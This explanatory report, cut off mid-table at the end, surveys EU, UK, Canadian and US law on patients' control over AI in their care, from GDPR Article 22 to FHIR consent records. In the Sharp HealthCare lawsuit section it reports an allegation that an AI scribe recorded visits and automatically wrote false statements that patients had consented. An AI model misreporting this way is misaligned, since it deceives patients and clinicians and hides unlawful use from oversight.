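Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. It describes a right not to be subject to such decisions, which sounds like something a patient has to claim. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a ban, which applies even if she never objects. There are three exceptions:

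- the decision is necessary for a contract with her;
- EU or national law authorises it;
- she has given explicit consent.

The rule is stricter for health data. A clinic may base an automated decision on such data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases. A contract is not enough, and neither is the need to provide care, which is the ground hospitals normally rely on to use records without asking. A doctor can look up Ruth's blood pressure on that ground, but it does not allow software to make a significant decision from the reading on its own.

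In practice, this comes close to a right to require a human. If no law authorises the software to decide, the clinic needs the patient's consent, which she can refuse. The exception for laws weakens this protection. A parliament could authorise automated renewals because doctors are scarce, and the clinic would then no longer need her consent.

The safeguards also depend on which exception applies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells people in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that these safeguards "may include" a right to human intervention. That is accurate when a law authorises the decision, because that law sets the safeguards. But if the clinic relies on consent, the patient must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

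These safeguards amount to retrospective review, since Article 22 does not require a person to review the decision before it takes effect. A patient who wants prior review has to withhold consent to the automated decision.

### What this would mean for Ruth

If Ruth's clinic were in Dublin, and no Irish law authorised software to decide on prescriptions, her instruction about dose changes would be the easiest to apply. A new dose clearly affects her significantly, so the clinic would need her explicit consent to let software decide alone. She has refused, so a clinician would have to take part in the decision.

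It is less clear whether automated renewals affect Ruth significantly. A refusal surely does, because she may run out of tablets. An approval gives her the tablets she asked for and seems to change nothing, but a wrong approval could hurt her if her kidneys had started to fail. The clinic cannot know what the software will decide before running it, so it should ask for explicit consent to automated renewals too. Ruth would give it, and she could withdraw it at any time.

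Article 22 would only partly support her instruction about the antidepressant. It would prevent software from deciding alone whether to renew her sertraline, but her doctor could still ask an AI system which antidepressant to try next, because the doctor would be making the decision.

The GDPR also requires consent to be freely given. Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025), in *High-reward, high-risk technologies*, question whether it is when someone must share personal data to use a health service. The same doubt applies if a clinic tells Ruth that she can either accept automated renewals or go without tablets. A clinic that relies on consent therefore has a legal reason to keep a human alternative, though the GDPR does not specify how quickly a human must respond.

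Ruth's consent would not be enough either. EU rules on cross-border care define a prescription as something issued by a member of a regulated health profession. Utah had to waive its own prescribing rules before its pilot could start, and a European country would probably have to change its rules too.

### When a score counts as a decision

The leading case on Article 22, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is about a loan. A lender had turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

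If that argument had succeeded, OQ could not have got a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have had no duty to explain an automated decision, since it had supposedly made none. The lender had made the decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case called this a gap in legal protection.

The CJEU answered in December 2023, interpreting Article 22 for the first time, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and that treating the score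 as mere preparation would have made Article 22 easy to circumvent.

A similar case could arise in a hospital if a company's software scored referrals for urgency and booking staff almost always gave out appointments in order of score. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score could itself be an automated decision, even though it looks like a recommendation because nothing happens until a member of staff acts on it. The risk of circumvention is the same, but this is an inference from a case about credit, and a court might see hospital appointments differently.

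### Is a quick approval enough?

It is harder to say whether Article 22 applies when a doctor approves forty AI renewals in a row, spending a few seconds on each. The clinic will argue that it doesn't, because a person made every decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* lends this some support, noting that meaningful clinician involvement may take a decision-support process outside the article. But under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a token gesture does not count as meaningful involvement. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

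SCHUFA weakens the clinic's position, but its test of whether a decision draws strongly on a score suits medicine badly, because doctors should draw strongly on software that is usually right. If strong reliance alone made a decision automated, an excellent tool for reading scans would face tighter rules than a mediocre one that doctors often ignored. For the same reason, frequent agreement with the software doesn't prove that doctors are approving its output without checking it.

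A better test is whether the doctor had a real chance to reach a different answer. A doctor with the record open, a minute or two to read it and the power to say no would probably count as meaningfully involved, even if she nearly always agreed. One who sees only a name, a drug and an "approve" button probably would not. If the doctor is not meaningfully involved, the clinic has been making automated decisions, and those decisions are unlawful without the patient's explicit consent or a suitable law.

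A patient who sees a doctor's name on her prescription will struggle to find out whether the doctor spent two minutes on it or two seconds. A regulator could ask the clinic for its records, but would probably do so only after someone complained.

### What a patient can have explained

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions that fall under Article 22 and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". It was long unclear how much organisations had to explain. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals are not binding and Article 22 contains no such right.

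The CJEU ruled on the right to an explanation of automated decisions in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested she could not afford it. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data to reach the result. Telling her how far different data would have led to a different result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

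This would be quite useful for Ruth. If software refused her renewal, the clinic might tell her that the decision was based on a blood pressure reading from March, and that a reading below a certain level would have led to approval. She could then point out that she had a newer reading. Ploug and Holm think that a patient contesting a diagnosis needs, among other things, similar information about what would cause it to be reconsidered.

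Large language models can give different answers to the same question, so a clinic using one may have to rerun the case several times to find out which reading would have changed the result.

### Article 22 may change

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make such decisions easier.

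The member states have been more cautious. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April 2026 explanatory note for their negotiators, described a compromise text that keeps the ban and its limited exceptions but would relax the contract exception. An automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would matter a good deal to a loan applicant but little to Ruth as long as the separate rule on health data remains, because that rule does not accept a contract as sufficient.

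White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states had agreed on a position on the wider reform. Final negotiations could not begin because the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position. For now, Article 22 applies as it stands.

### The AI Act and human oversight

The GDPR regulates what an organisation does with a person's data, while the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, including ones that only advise. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into at least the second-lowest risk class for medical devices, which makes it high-risk under the Act.

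The company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, the hospital or clinic that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent staff, monitor how the system runs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

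The person overseeing the software works for the clinic, and the Act does not generally require that person to approve each action. A nurse who watched a hundred automated dose changes on a dashboard, and could halt the system if something looked wrong, might meet the requirement. Ruth would benefit from that oversight, but she could not insist that someone check her own dose before it changed. The complaint that EU rules neglect individual patients' preferences seems most justified here.

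The six-month minimum for logs is also short. If Ruth learned after eight months that a dose change had harmed her, the clinic might already have deleted the record of what the software did, unless another law required the clinic to keep it.

Many of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement bodies. According to the law firm CMS, the rules will now apply from December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI was not postponed and generally applies from August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

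| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| **Help staff understand AI** | Providers and deployers | February 2025; weaker since July 2026 |
| **Tell people they are dealing with AI** | Providers | August 2026 |
| **Human oversight and logs for emergency triage systems** | Providers and deployers | December 2027 |
| **Human oversight and logs for AI medical devices** | Providers and deployers | August 2028 |

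The duty to train staff is now weaker, which matters for human review. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff learn about it, which is easier to satisfy with a short online course.

The Commission could also reduce the duties for medical devices before they take effect, because the amending regulation lets it limit particular requirements where the law for a type of product already gives equivalent protection. Until August 2028, European device law alone determines whether AI medical devices meet the standards for sale.

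The AI Act currently gives patients little beyond notice that they are dealing with AI, and only when they interact with it directly. If Ruth answered a chatbot's questions to renew her tablets, she would have to be told that the chatbot was AI, unless this was obvious. If software renewed them from her records without contacting her, this duty would not apply, and she would depend on the GDPR's duty to tell her about automated decisions.

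### An explanation for some patients

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation that is broader than the GDPR's in one way, because it applies even if a human made the final decision. The decision must have relied on the output of certain high-risk systems and significantly affected someone in a way she considers harmful. She can then ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

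However, it covers only systems listed in the Act's third annex. These include emergency triage systems, but not software that is high-risk merely because it is a medical device. A woman whom a hospital left waiting for hours after an AI assessment could therefore ask for an explanation under the Act. If Ruth's doctor had raised her dose because a medical device recommended it, she would not have that right. She couldn't use the GDPR's rules on automated decisions either, because her doctor had made the decision. She would have to rely on doctors' ordinary duty to explain treatment, which may not extend to the software. This difference seems unjustified, since a dose change can harm a patient as much as a long wait.

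Even for triage, the right probably won't mean much until December 2027, when the rules for those systems start to apply.

Patients will soon find it easier to claim compensation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* explains that the EU's revised rules on defective products treat software as a product, and cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and to presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the patient to prove. These rules may give companies a reason to be careful, but they don't give patients any control before harm occurs. Negligence claims against doctors still depend on national law.

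### How national rules differ

Ruth's position would vary considerably from one country to another. The table leaves out prescribing rules, which may forbid automated renewals altogether.

| | When must someone tell her about AI? | Can she stop software from deciding alone? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU in general** | When she deals with AI directly, or when software decides alone | Usually, by withholding explicit consent |
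| **Italy** | Whenever AI is used in her care | She doesn't need to, because a doctor must decide |
| **France** | Also when a clinician uses a medical device that learned from large datasets | Usually, by withholding explicit consent |
| **United Kingdom** | When software decides alone | Usually, by withholding explicit consent |
| **Quebec** | When software decides alone | Not under privacy law, but she can ask for a review |

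None of these rules gives her a general right to stop her doctor from consulting AI.

Italy's Law 132/2025 has the broadest duty to inform patients. It applies whenever AI is used in their care, whereas Rodriguez's proposed rule for the United States would exempt background tools. The law also always leaves decisions about prevention, diagnosis and treatment to doctors, even for patients who don't want a human to decide. Ruth would have a doctor decide her dose changes, as she wants, but she could not have a routine renewal of her blood pressure tablets without a doctor, even if she agreed to it.

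Since 2021, a French bioethics law has required clinicians to make sure patients know when prevention, diagnosis or care involves a medical device whose algorithm learned from large datasets. Clinicians must also make sure patients are told about the resulting interpretation. This duty does not give patients a right to refuse the device's use. It also applies only to algorithms that learned from data, so it would not cover Ruth's renewals if the software followed rules that doctors had written by hand, even if it made the decision alone.

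The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* explains. The Act's data protection provisions are all in force, according to *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* by the ICO, the UK's regulator. For most data, the Act replaced a general ban with permission subject to safeguards. People must get information about the decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

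The reform makes an exception for health data, so it changes less for patients than for people applying for loans or jobs. A significant automated decision that uses health data still needs explicit consent, unless there is a substantial public interest and a contract or law requires or allows the decision. Ruth could give or withhold consent in Leeds much as she could in Dublin.

British law is clearer than the EU's about quick approvals. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and a token click doesn't qualify as meaningful. But ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement do, so they could require proper review or declare that a brief check is enough. Either change would alter a patient's rights even if the doctor did nothing differently.

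In Canada, the provinces run most health care, and Quebec has some of the most detailed rules on automated decisions. When an organisation there makes a fully automated decision about a person, it must tell her so no later than when it tells her the result. If she asks, it must explain which personal information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. It must also give her a chance to put her case to a member of staff who can review the decision.

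This fits a refused renewal much better than a changed dose, which Ruth might hear about only on the day she starts taking it.

Corfmat and colleagues note that Quebec's rules on treatment entitle a patient to know which professional carries out her treatment, but not necessarily whether that professional used AI to make the diagnosis. Her doctor might therefore not have to tell her that software had found her tumour.

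### A right to human contact

The proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights would add a right to meaningful human contact, which these laws lack because Article 22 and its British successor cover only human involvement in a decision.

The charter is only a proposal, and its value would depend on details such as when the contact must take place. If it could take place after the decision, a phone call to tell Ruth about her new antidepressant might satisfy the charter, but she wants to talk to her doctor while they are still deciding.

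## What United States law gives patients

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. Patients' rights come from court decisions about informed consent, federal privacy law and the statutes of their state. These can protect patients better against software that records their conversations with doctors than against software that helps to treat them.

### Two tests for what a doctor must disclose

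A patient who discovers that her doctor used AI without telling her could sue for lack of informed consent. Whether the doctor should have told her depends on which of two tests her state's courts apply. Cohen (2020) explains in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that the states divide roughly evenly between them:

- **The reasonable physician.** A doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in similar circumstances. The Kansas Supreme Court set out this test in *Natanson v. Kline* in 1960.
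- **The reasonable patient.** A doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant in deciding whether to go ahead. This test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 case about a young man whose doctor had not told him that surgery for back pain carried a risk of paralysis.

The physician test gives patients little protection when a technology is new, because a doctor who doesn't mention AI is acting as a reasonable doctor does if few other doctors mention it.

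The patient test depends on whether the information would matter to a reasonable person's decision about the treatment. It looks more promising, since most people in Pew's survey wanted providers to tell them about AI, but a patient may badly want to know that AI helped choose her tablets and still take them. Cohen suggests showing people the same medical recommendation with and without a mention of AI to see whether their decisions change. The results would not settle the legal question, because a court must also judge what a reasonable person ought to care about.

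Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures. In those states, neither test would apply to Ruth's tablets.

### Whether either test covers AI

Cohen concludes that a doctor usually doesn't have to tell a patient about AI that helped her reach a recommendation. AI looks like another input to her judgment, similar to the half-remembered lectures, journal articles and recent patients that no court expects doctors to list.

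A doctor's duty to tell patients about an AI depends little on whether anyone can explain how it works. For a long time nobody could explain how aspirin worked, but doctors had good reason to think it did. A doctor who chose a drug by shaking a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, would have no such reason, and a patient would want to know. By this reasoning, a doctor should disclose that she relied on a tool nobody has properly tested. Cohen reasonably asks why the law would not simply require the testing.

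Patients have a better argument if they compare AI to a substitute doctor. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey man said he had asked a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones, but two of the urologist's colleagues operated instead. The state's supreme court held that a patient has the right to choose his surgeon and refuse a replacement. Oklahoma's supreme court later held that a surgeon needs consent before someone who is not a doctor performs significant parts of an operation. Cohen thinks a court might extend these rulings to diagnosis, for example if a patient went to see a famous diagnostician and a junior colleague did the work without the patient's knowledge.

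Rodriguez uses some of the same comparisons to argue for a new duty to disclose AI. Cohen thinks they fit best when AI replaces the doctor completely, and poorly when it supplies one input among many. That would make them more useful for challenging autonomous AI actions than for challenging the AI recommendations Cohen mostly had in mind. But the decided cases concern surgery, so the comparisons are harder to apply to something as different as renewing a prescription.

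Cohen identifies four situations in which a patient's claim is more plausible, though still far from certain:

- She asks about AI and the doctor misleads her.
- The AI has a central role in the decision, or the doctor follows it automatically.
- The hospital uses the AI for a purpose that may conflict with her interests, such as cutting costs.
- The doctor has no good reason to believe that the AI makes good decisions.

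The first is the most useful in practice, because any patient can ask. If Ruth asks whether software chose her new dose and her doctor falsely says no, she has a better legal claim than if she had not asked. The claim could still fail, since at least one court has rejected an informed consent claim from a patient whose surgeon misled her about his experience, though it suggested that she might sue for fraud.

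No American court appears to have published a ruling yet on whether a doctor must tell a patient about AI before treating her. *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent* (Cohen and Slottje, 2024) still describes uncertainty about how informed consent doctrine applies. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke, one of the critics of Utah's pilot, says there is little case law and that doctors do not necessarily have a duty to disclose AI in most cases.

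### What a patient would have to prove

A patient who persuaded a court that her doctor should have told her would also have to prove that the undisclosed risk harmed her. She would also have to show that she, or a prudent person in her position, would have decided differently if she had known.

Suppose software raises Ruth's dose without anyone checking and she faints. Most patients would struggle to prove that they would have refused the change. Ruth could point to her instruction that a clinician must approve any dose change, but her own view would count for less in a state where the test is what a prudent person would have decided. If the new dose suited her, she would have no claim, even though the clinic ignored her instruction.

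Courts have sometimes treated an operation by a substitute surgeon as battery, meaning unauthorised physical contact. A patient can win a battery case without having been injured, but battery probably doesn't cover software that sends a prescription to a pharmacy, because the software doesn't touch the patient.

It is also unclear whom a patient could sue, because the duty to get informed consent normally falls on the doctor and an autonomous system may act without one. One possibility is the hospital. In *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services*, a Utah appeals court held that a hospital should have its own duty to get consent when it authorises unfamiliar equipment. The hospital in that case had let staff use a ventilator that was only there for a sales demonstration. The ventilator failed while they were moving a badly injured child, who died shortly afterwards. A hospital that lets new software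 change doses seems to be in a similar position, but Cohen notes that the ruling has had little influence.

Informed consent law doesn't give patients a right to care without AI, even if every doctor within reach uses it. Cohen sees no legal wrong in this if AI improves care, just as nobody has a right to an outdated blood test. In 2020 Cohen doubted that AI would become so common in the foreseeable future, but it is already much harder to avoid. In *Disclosure Without Control*, Ashoo (2026) cites a 2026 AMA survey in which 72% of physicians reported using AI for at least one of 17 purposes, some of them clerical.

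### Why HIPAA gives patients little control

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, mostly doesn't let patients keep their records away from AI, though many Americans would probably expect it to. Under its privacy rule, a provider may use and share a patient's information without her consent for treatment, payment and health care operations. "Operations" covers much of the work of running a clinic, including checking the quality of care. A clinic that runs Ruth's records through software to choose her dose is using them for treatment. It can also send them to an outside company that does this work, as long as a contract limits what the company may do with them.

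Patients have the right to ask a provider to restrict how it uses or shares their health information, but the provider can usually refuse. For example, a patient could ask her clinic not to send her notes about depression to an AI company. The clinic will probably refuse if the company's software is built into its record system. If it agrees, it must honor the restriction until it properly ends the agreement, except when the information is needed to treat her in an emergency.

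A patient who pays for a service in full herself can stop the provider from telling her health insurer about it for payment or operations. This is the one restriction that a provider generally cannot refuse. It might keep information about the visit out of the insurer's algorithms, but not out of the clinic's.

HIPAA regulates data, so even a perfect restriction would control AI only indirectly. Software cannot change a dose using records it never receives. But withholding records the software needs to work safely is a poor way for Ruth to express a preference about who makes decisions. HIPAA also leaves stricter state privacy laws in place, and some of these give patients much more protection.

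### What state laws give patients

State laws on medical AI differ mainly in what the patient gets from them.

| Law | When it applies | What the patient gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Texas HB 149** | A provider uses AI in connection with health care or treatment | Notice |
| **Rhode Island's law on visit notes** | AI documents a visit | Notice, and a provider who checks the note |
| **California AB 3030** | Generative AI writes to or speaks with her about her health, and no licensed provider reviews the message | Notice, and instructions for reaching a human |
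| **Illinois HB 1806 and Rhode Island S 2197** | A therapist uses AI | A choice about AI in recorded sessions, and a human who makes the therapeutic decisions |
| **California SB 1120** | A health insurer decides whether care is medically necessary | A decision by a licensed professional |

Texas has the broadest duty to notify patients about the use of AI. The provider must generally tell the patient no later than the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The patient may therefore not learn about the AI until the day it is used, and the law gives her no right to refuse it. The state attorney general enforces the law, and patients cannot sue under it.

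California's AB 3030 covers only messages about a patient's health. If software changed Ruth's dose, the law would apply to the message telling her about the change, but not to the change itself. The clinic doesn't have to mention AI if a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Doctors often miss errors in AI drafts, so under this exemption patients can lose the warning and still get an unreliable message.

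The law's route to a human is also limited. *AI disclosure in healthcare* (Knutsson, 2026) describes it as a way to reach a healthcare professional, but the clinic can comply by directing the patient to another employee instead. Whoever the patient reaches has no duty under this law to review what the AI did.

Rhode Island passed three laws on AI and health in June 2026. One requires providers to tell patients when AI documents a visit and to check the note for accuracy, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). The duty does not extend to other uses, such as reading X-rays, according to Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026), so patients may not be told about those uses.

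It is less clear whether the patient can decline the note-taking. JUCM, an urgent care journal, says the law requires an opt-out process, but the summaries from Nixon Peabody and Data Protection Report mention only notice and review.

### Consent in therapy, and human decisions about coverage

The therapy laws in Illinois and Rhode Island come closest to giving patients control over AI in treatment, but the consent they require mainly covers a recording and what software may do with it. In Illinois, a therapist who wants to use AI with a recorded or transcribed session must tell the patient in writing what the AI will do and get her consent. Rhode Island's law is similar, and Orrick's *Rhode Island* dates it to 22 June 2026.

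In both states, a therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, even if the patient agrees. The Illinois statute does allow AI to produce a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it, although Super Lawyers' *AI in Healthcare* says that AI cannot generate one there. Illinois is therefore one of the few places where the law requires a professional to review an AI's work on a patient's treatment before it is used.

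The Illinois act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so these limits are aimed at psychologists and counsellors, not at the doctor who prescribes Ruth's antidepressant, sertraline.

States have been more willing to require human decisions from insurers. California's SB 1120 allows only a licensed professional to deny, delay or change care because it is not medically necessary, and patients do not have to request a human decision. An Alabama law, in force since October, requires insurers that use AI for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) to consider the patient's own history and circumstances (Holland & Knight, 2026). An Indiana law forbids insurers to rely on AI alone to downcode a claim (pay for a cheaper service than the one the provider billed) unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's record.

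These laws are about who pays for treatment, although a refusal to pay can easily end it. They also don't apply to approvals, so if an insurer's software wrongly approves payment for a harmful drug, no professional has to review the decision.

### Can a patient demand a review?

None of the laws in the table lets a patient demand that a clinician review an AI's clinical action. They require that patients be told about AI, that patients consent to some uses of it, or that a human make the decision whether or not the patient wants that.

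Colorado's 2024 AI law would have let people appeal certain adverse decisions, including ones about health care services, with human review where technically feasible. Patients could have obtained this review only after a decision was made. The law exempted many AI recommendations that a clinician had to act on, so it would have mattered most where software decided alone. It never took effect in that form. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that a December 2025 order by President Trump named it as an onerous state law, and that Colorado rewrote it in May 2026.

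The clearest right to a clinician's review is in Utah's contract with Doctronic. That right exists because the state waived its ordinary prescribing rules and had to replace them with something.

Those ordinary rules are probably what protects most American patients from autonomous AI actions at present. States generally reserve prescribing and diagnosis for licensed people, so a clinic cannot let software change Ruth's doses on its own. She does not have to request this protection, but she also cannot waive it to let software handle the renewals she finds a chore.

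### California's two new laws and two vetoes

California made this kind of protection explicit in autumn 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI bills. He vetoed two others. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) describes all four.

| Bill | What it does or would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **AB 1979** | Bars AI from independently doing work reserved for licensed clinicians, and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment | Signed |
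| **SB 503** | Requires developers and users of AI to identify, document and reduce certain risks of bias | Signed |
| **AB 2575** | Would have protected clinicians who override AI, and limited attempts to blame them when they don't | Vetoed |
| **SB 903** | Would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result | Vetoed |

AB 1979 also applies California's medical confidentiality law to health care chatbots. For Ruth, its main effect would be to keep a person in charge of her dose changes, as she wants. It doesn't appear to let her ask how closely that person reviewed them. The phrase "reasonable steps" also gives health facilities considerable discretion.

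The veto of AB 2575 matters to patients as well as doctors, because prior review does little to protect patients if the reviewer is afraid to disagree with software her employer has bought. Newsom objected that the bill would have made the state's Labor Commissioner, who handles workplace complaints, judge questions of clinical standards. That is a fair objection to the choice of official, but another bill could give the job to someone else. Newsom did not discuss the separate provision on blame in his veto message. With the bill vetoed, doctors keep whatever protection existing law gives them.

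Governor Newsom thought SB 903 was too broad, partly because it would have required a professional to directly approve even routine screening results, and he invited lawmakers to try again with a narrower bill. Research on human review gives this objection some support, since a clinician who has to approve hundreds of routine scores may pay less attention to the few that matter. But a low score on a depression questionnaire can be wrong because the patient was embarrassed to answer honestly, and a clinician who spoke to her might notice.

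### Letting software hold the licence

The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would allow an AI system to count as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if state law permits it and the FDA authorises it. Congress has not passed the bill, which is very short and contains nothing about patient consent or a human alternative.

Licensing AI to prescribe would remove the protection that patients now get from rules written for human prescribers. Today a licensed person is usually responsible for a patient's prescription, even if the patient doesn't ask for this. If software could hold that role, patients would need some other right to insist on a person, and the consent doctrine Cohen describes is unlikely to provide one. Lawmakers who want to license AI could include a right to a clinician's review in the same bill, much as Utah did in its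 contract.

### The Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

Patients have so far had more legal options when AI listens to them, because some states have strict laws against secret recording. In California, everyone in a confidential conversation must agree before anyone records it. A person recorded unlawfully may be able to claim $5,000 per violation without having to show that the recording harmed her.

On 26 November 2025, a patient named Jose Saucedo brought a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego. It concerns Abridge, an app that records a visit and drafts the clinician's note. The complaint alleges the following, as de Marco (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*:

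- Sharp began using Abridge in April 2025 and did not tell patients about the recording or let them opt out.
- The app recorded Saucedo's appointment that July and sent the audio to Abridge's servers, where the company's employees could review it.
- Saucedo found out from the notes of the visit, which stated that patients "were advised" of the recording and had "consented". Saucedo says neither was true.
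- The clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording, but said that the audio might stay on the company's servers for about a month.

Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent* adds that the recording was made on a clinician's device during a routine physical examination. According to Fisher Phillips' *New class action targets healthcare AI recordings*, the complaint relies on California's medical confidentiality law as well as its recording law. It asks for damages, corrected medical records and a court order against using the tool without proper consent. Saucedo's lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At $5,000 each, that would come to over $500 million.

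These are one side's allegations, and Sharp has declined to comment. No ruling on the claims appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

If the allegation about the notes is true, it is more troubling than the missing consent, because a clinician who reads that the patient agreed has less reason to ask her than one who finds no record of consent. The complaint says the app added the statement automatically, so the app would have been creating evidence that its own use was lawful. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, recommends turning off any such default text and having a person confirm the consent.

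Similar lawsuits have followed. In April 2026, three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California (Potter Handy, *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026). The patients argue that the violation occurs at the moment of recording, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. If a court agrees, a hospital could not defend itself by showing that it handled the audio carefully afterwards. O'Brien (2026) reports a case under Pennsylvania's recording law in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*. In Ohio, a lawsuit claims that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge use recordings to improve its products (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

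All of these cases are about data. The software drafted notes and did not treat anyone. If it had changed a patient's dose based on her records, without recording a conversation, she would have had no claim under California's recording law.

In one of the first American rulings on the subject, a Washington State judge held that a patient had no legal right to the audio from an ambient AI recording, according to AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The judge considered the audio administrative material, similar to a doctor's handwritten notes. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but if they follow it, a patient who says she never agreed to a recording may be unable to get the only evidence that could prove it.

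## How a patient's preference is written down and stored

Ruth's clinic cannot follow her three instructions unless it records them in a form that software can apply. A note in her file reading "prefers her doctor for depression" might help a nurse who opened it, but it is too vague for a renewal system, which has to determine whether one action on one drug is allowed.

Health care has a standard format for recording consent, but its designers intended it for controlling access to data. Most proposals for extending it to AI are also about data, so applying them to autonomous AI actions takes some guesswork.

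### What the record has to contain

A usable record needs at least seven elements. For Ruth's instruction about dose changes, they might look like this:

| Element | Ruth's instruction |
|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Ruth |
| **Action** | Change the daily dose |
| **System** | Any AI the clinic uses |
| **Drug or condition** | Hydrochlorothiazide, for blood pressure |
| **Setting** (act alone, prior review or never) | Prior review |
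| **Period** | Until her next yearly check-up |
| **Exceptions** | Two 12.5 mg tablets in place of one 25 mg tablet count as a renewal |

Ruth never mentioned tablet strengths, so someone at the clinic would have to ask her.

Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, proposes a similar record for robots that pass tasks to one another. The framework, CoRVE, stores consent as a tuple (an ordered list) of six parts, ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩:

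- H is the person who consents.
- A is the set of action types she authorises.
- S is where they may happen, such as a room or a part of the body.
- T is the start and end of the permission.
- E is what she has excluded.
- P is whether a robot may pass the permission on to another, which defaults to no.

The tuple has no field for a drug, a named system or a review setting. Ruth could authorise or exclude dose changes, but she could not ask for a doctor to approve them first. The last part, P, would still be worth adopting, because Ruth's permission would not automatically carry over if the clinic's renewal agent handed a case to another company's agent.

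Haklidir also proposes a score for deciding when to ask the patient again. In the worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse, which passes a medicine to a pharmacy robot, which passes it to a bedside robot. The score is a weighted sum of four values, which for giving the medicine are how irreversible the action is (0.6), how much of the consent's lifetime has passed (0.375), how many times robots have handed on the task (0.6) and how vague the original consent was (0.3). Irreversibility counts for 40% of the total and each of the others for 20%, which gives 0.495. This is above the threshold of 0.45, so the bedside robot must ask. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can do it without asking. The weights and threshold are illustrative, and a slightly higher threshold would have let the bedside robot give the medicine without asking. Haklidir has not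 built or tested CoRVE, and it does not yet handle a patient who withdraws consent.

### How FHIR records consent

FHIR has a format called Consent, which HL7, the organisation that publishes FHIR, describes in HL7's *Resource Consent*. That page is a draft of the next version, R6. The current version from HL7, R5, has nearly the same fields:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| **Status** | Whether the consent is a draft, active or inactive |
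| **Category** | The kind of consent, such as privacy, treatment or research |
| **Subject and grantor** | The patient, and whoever gave the permission, who may be a relative |
| **Grantee** | The person or organisation that agrees to comply |
| **Manager and controller** | Who maintains the record, and who enforces it |
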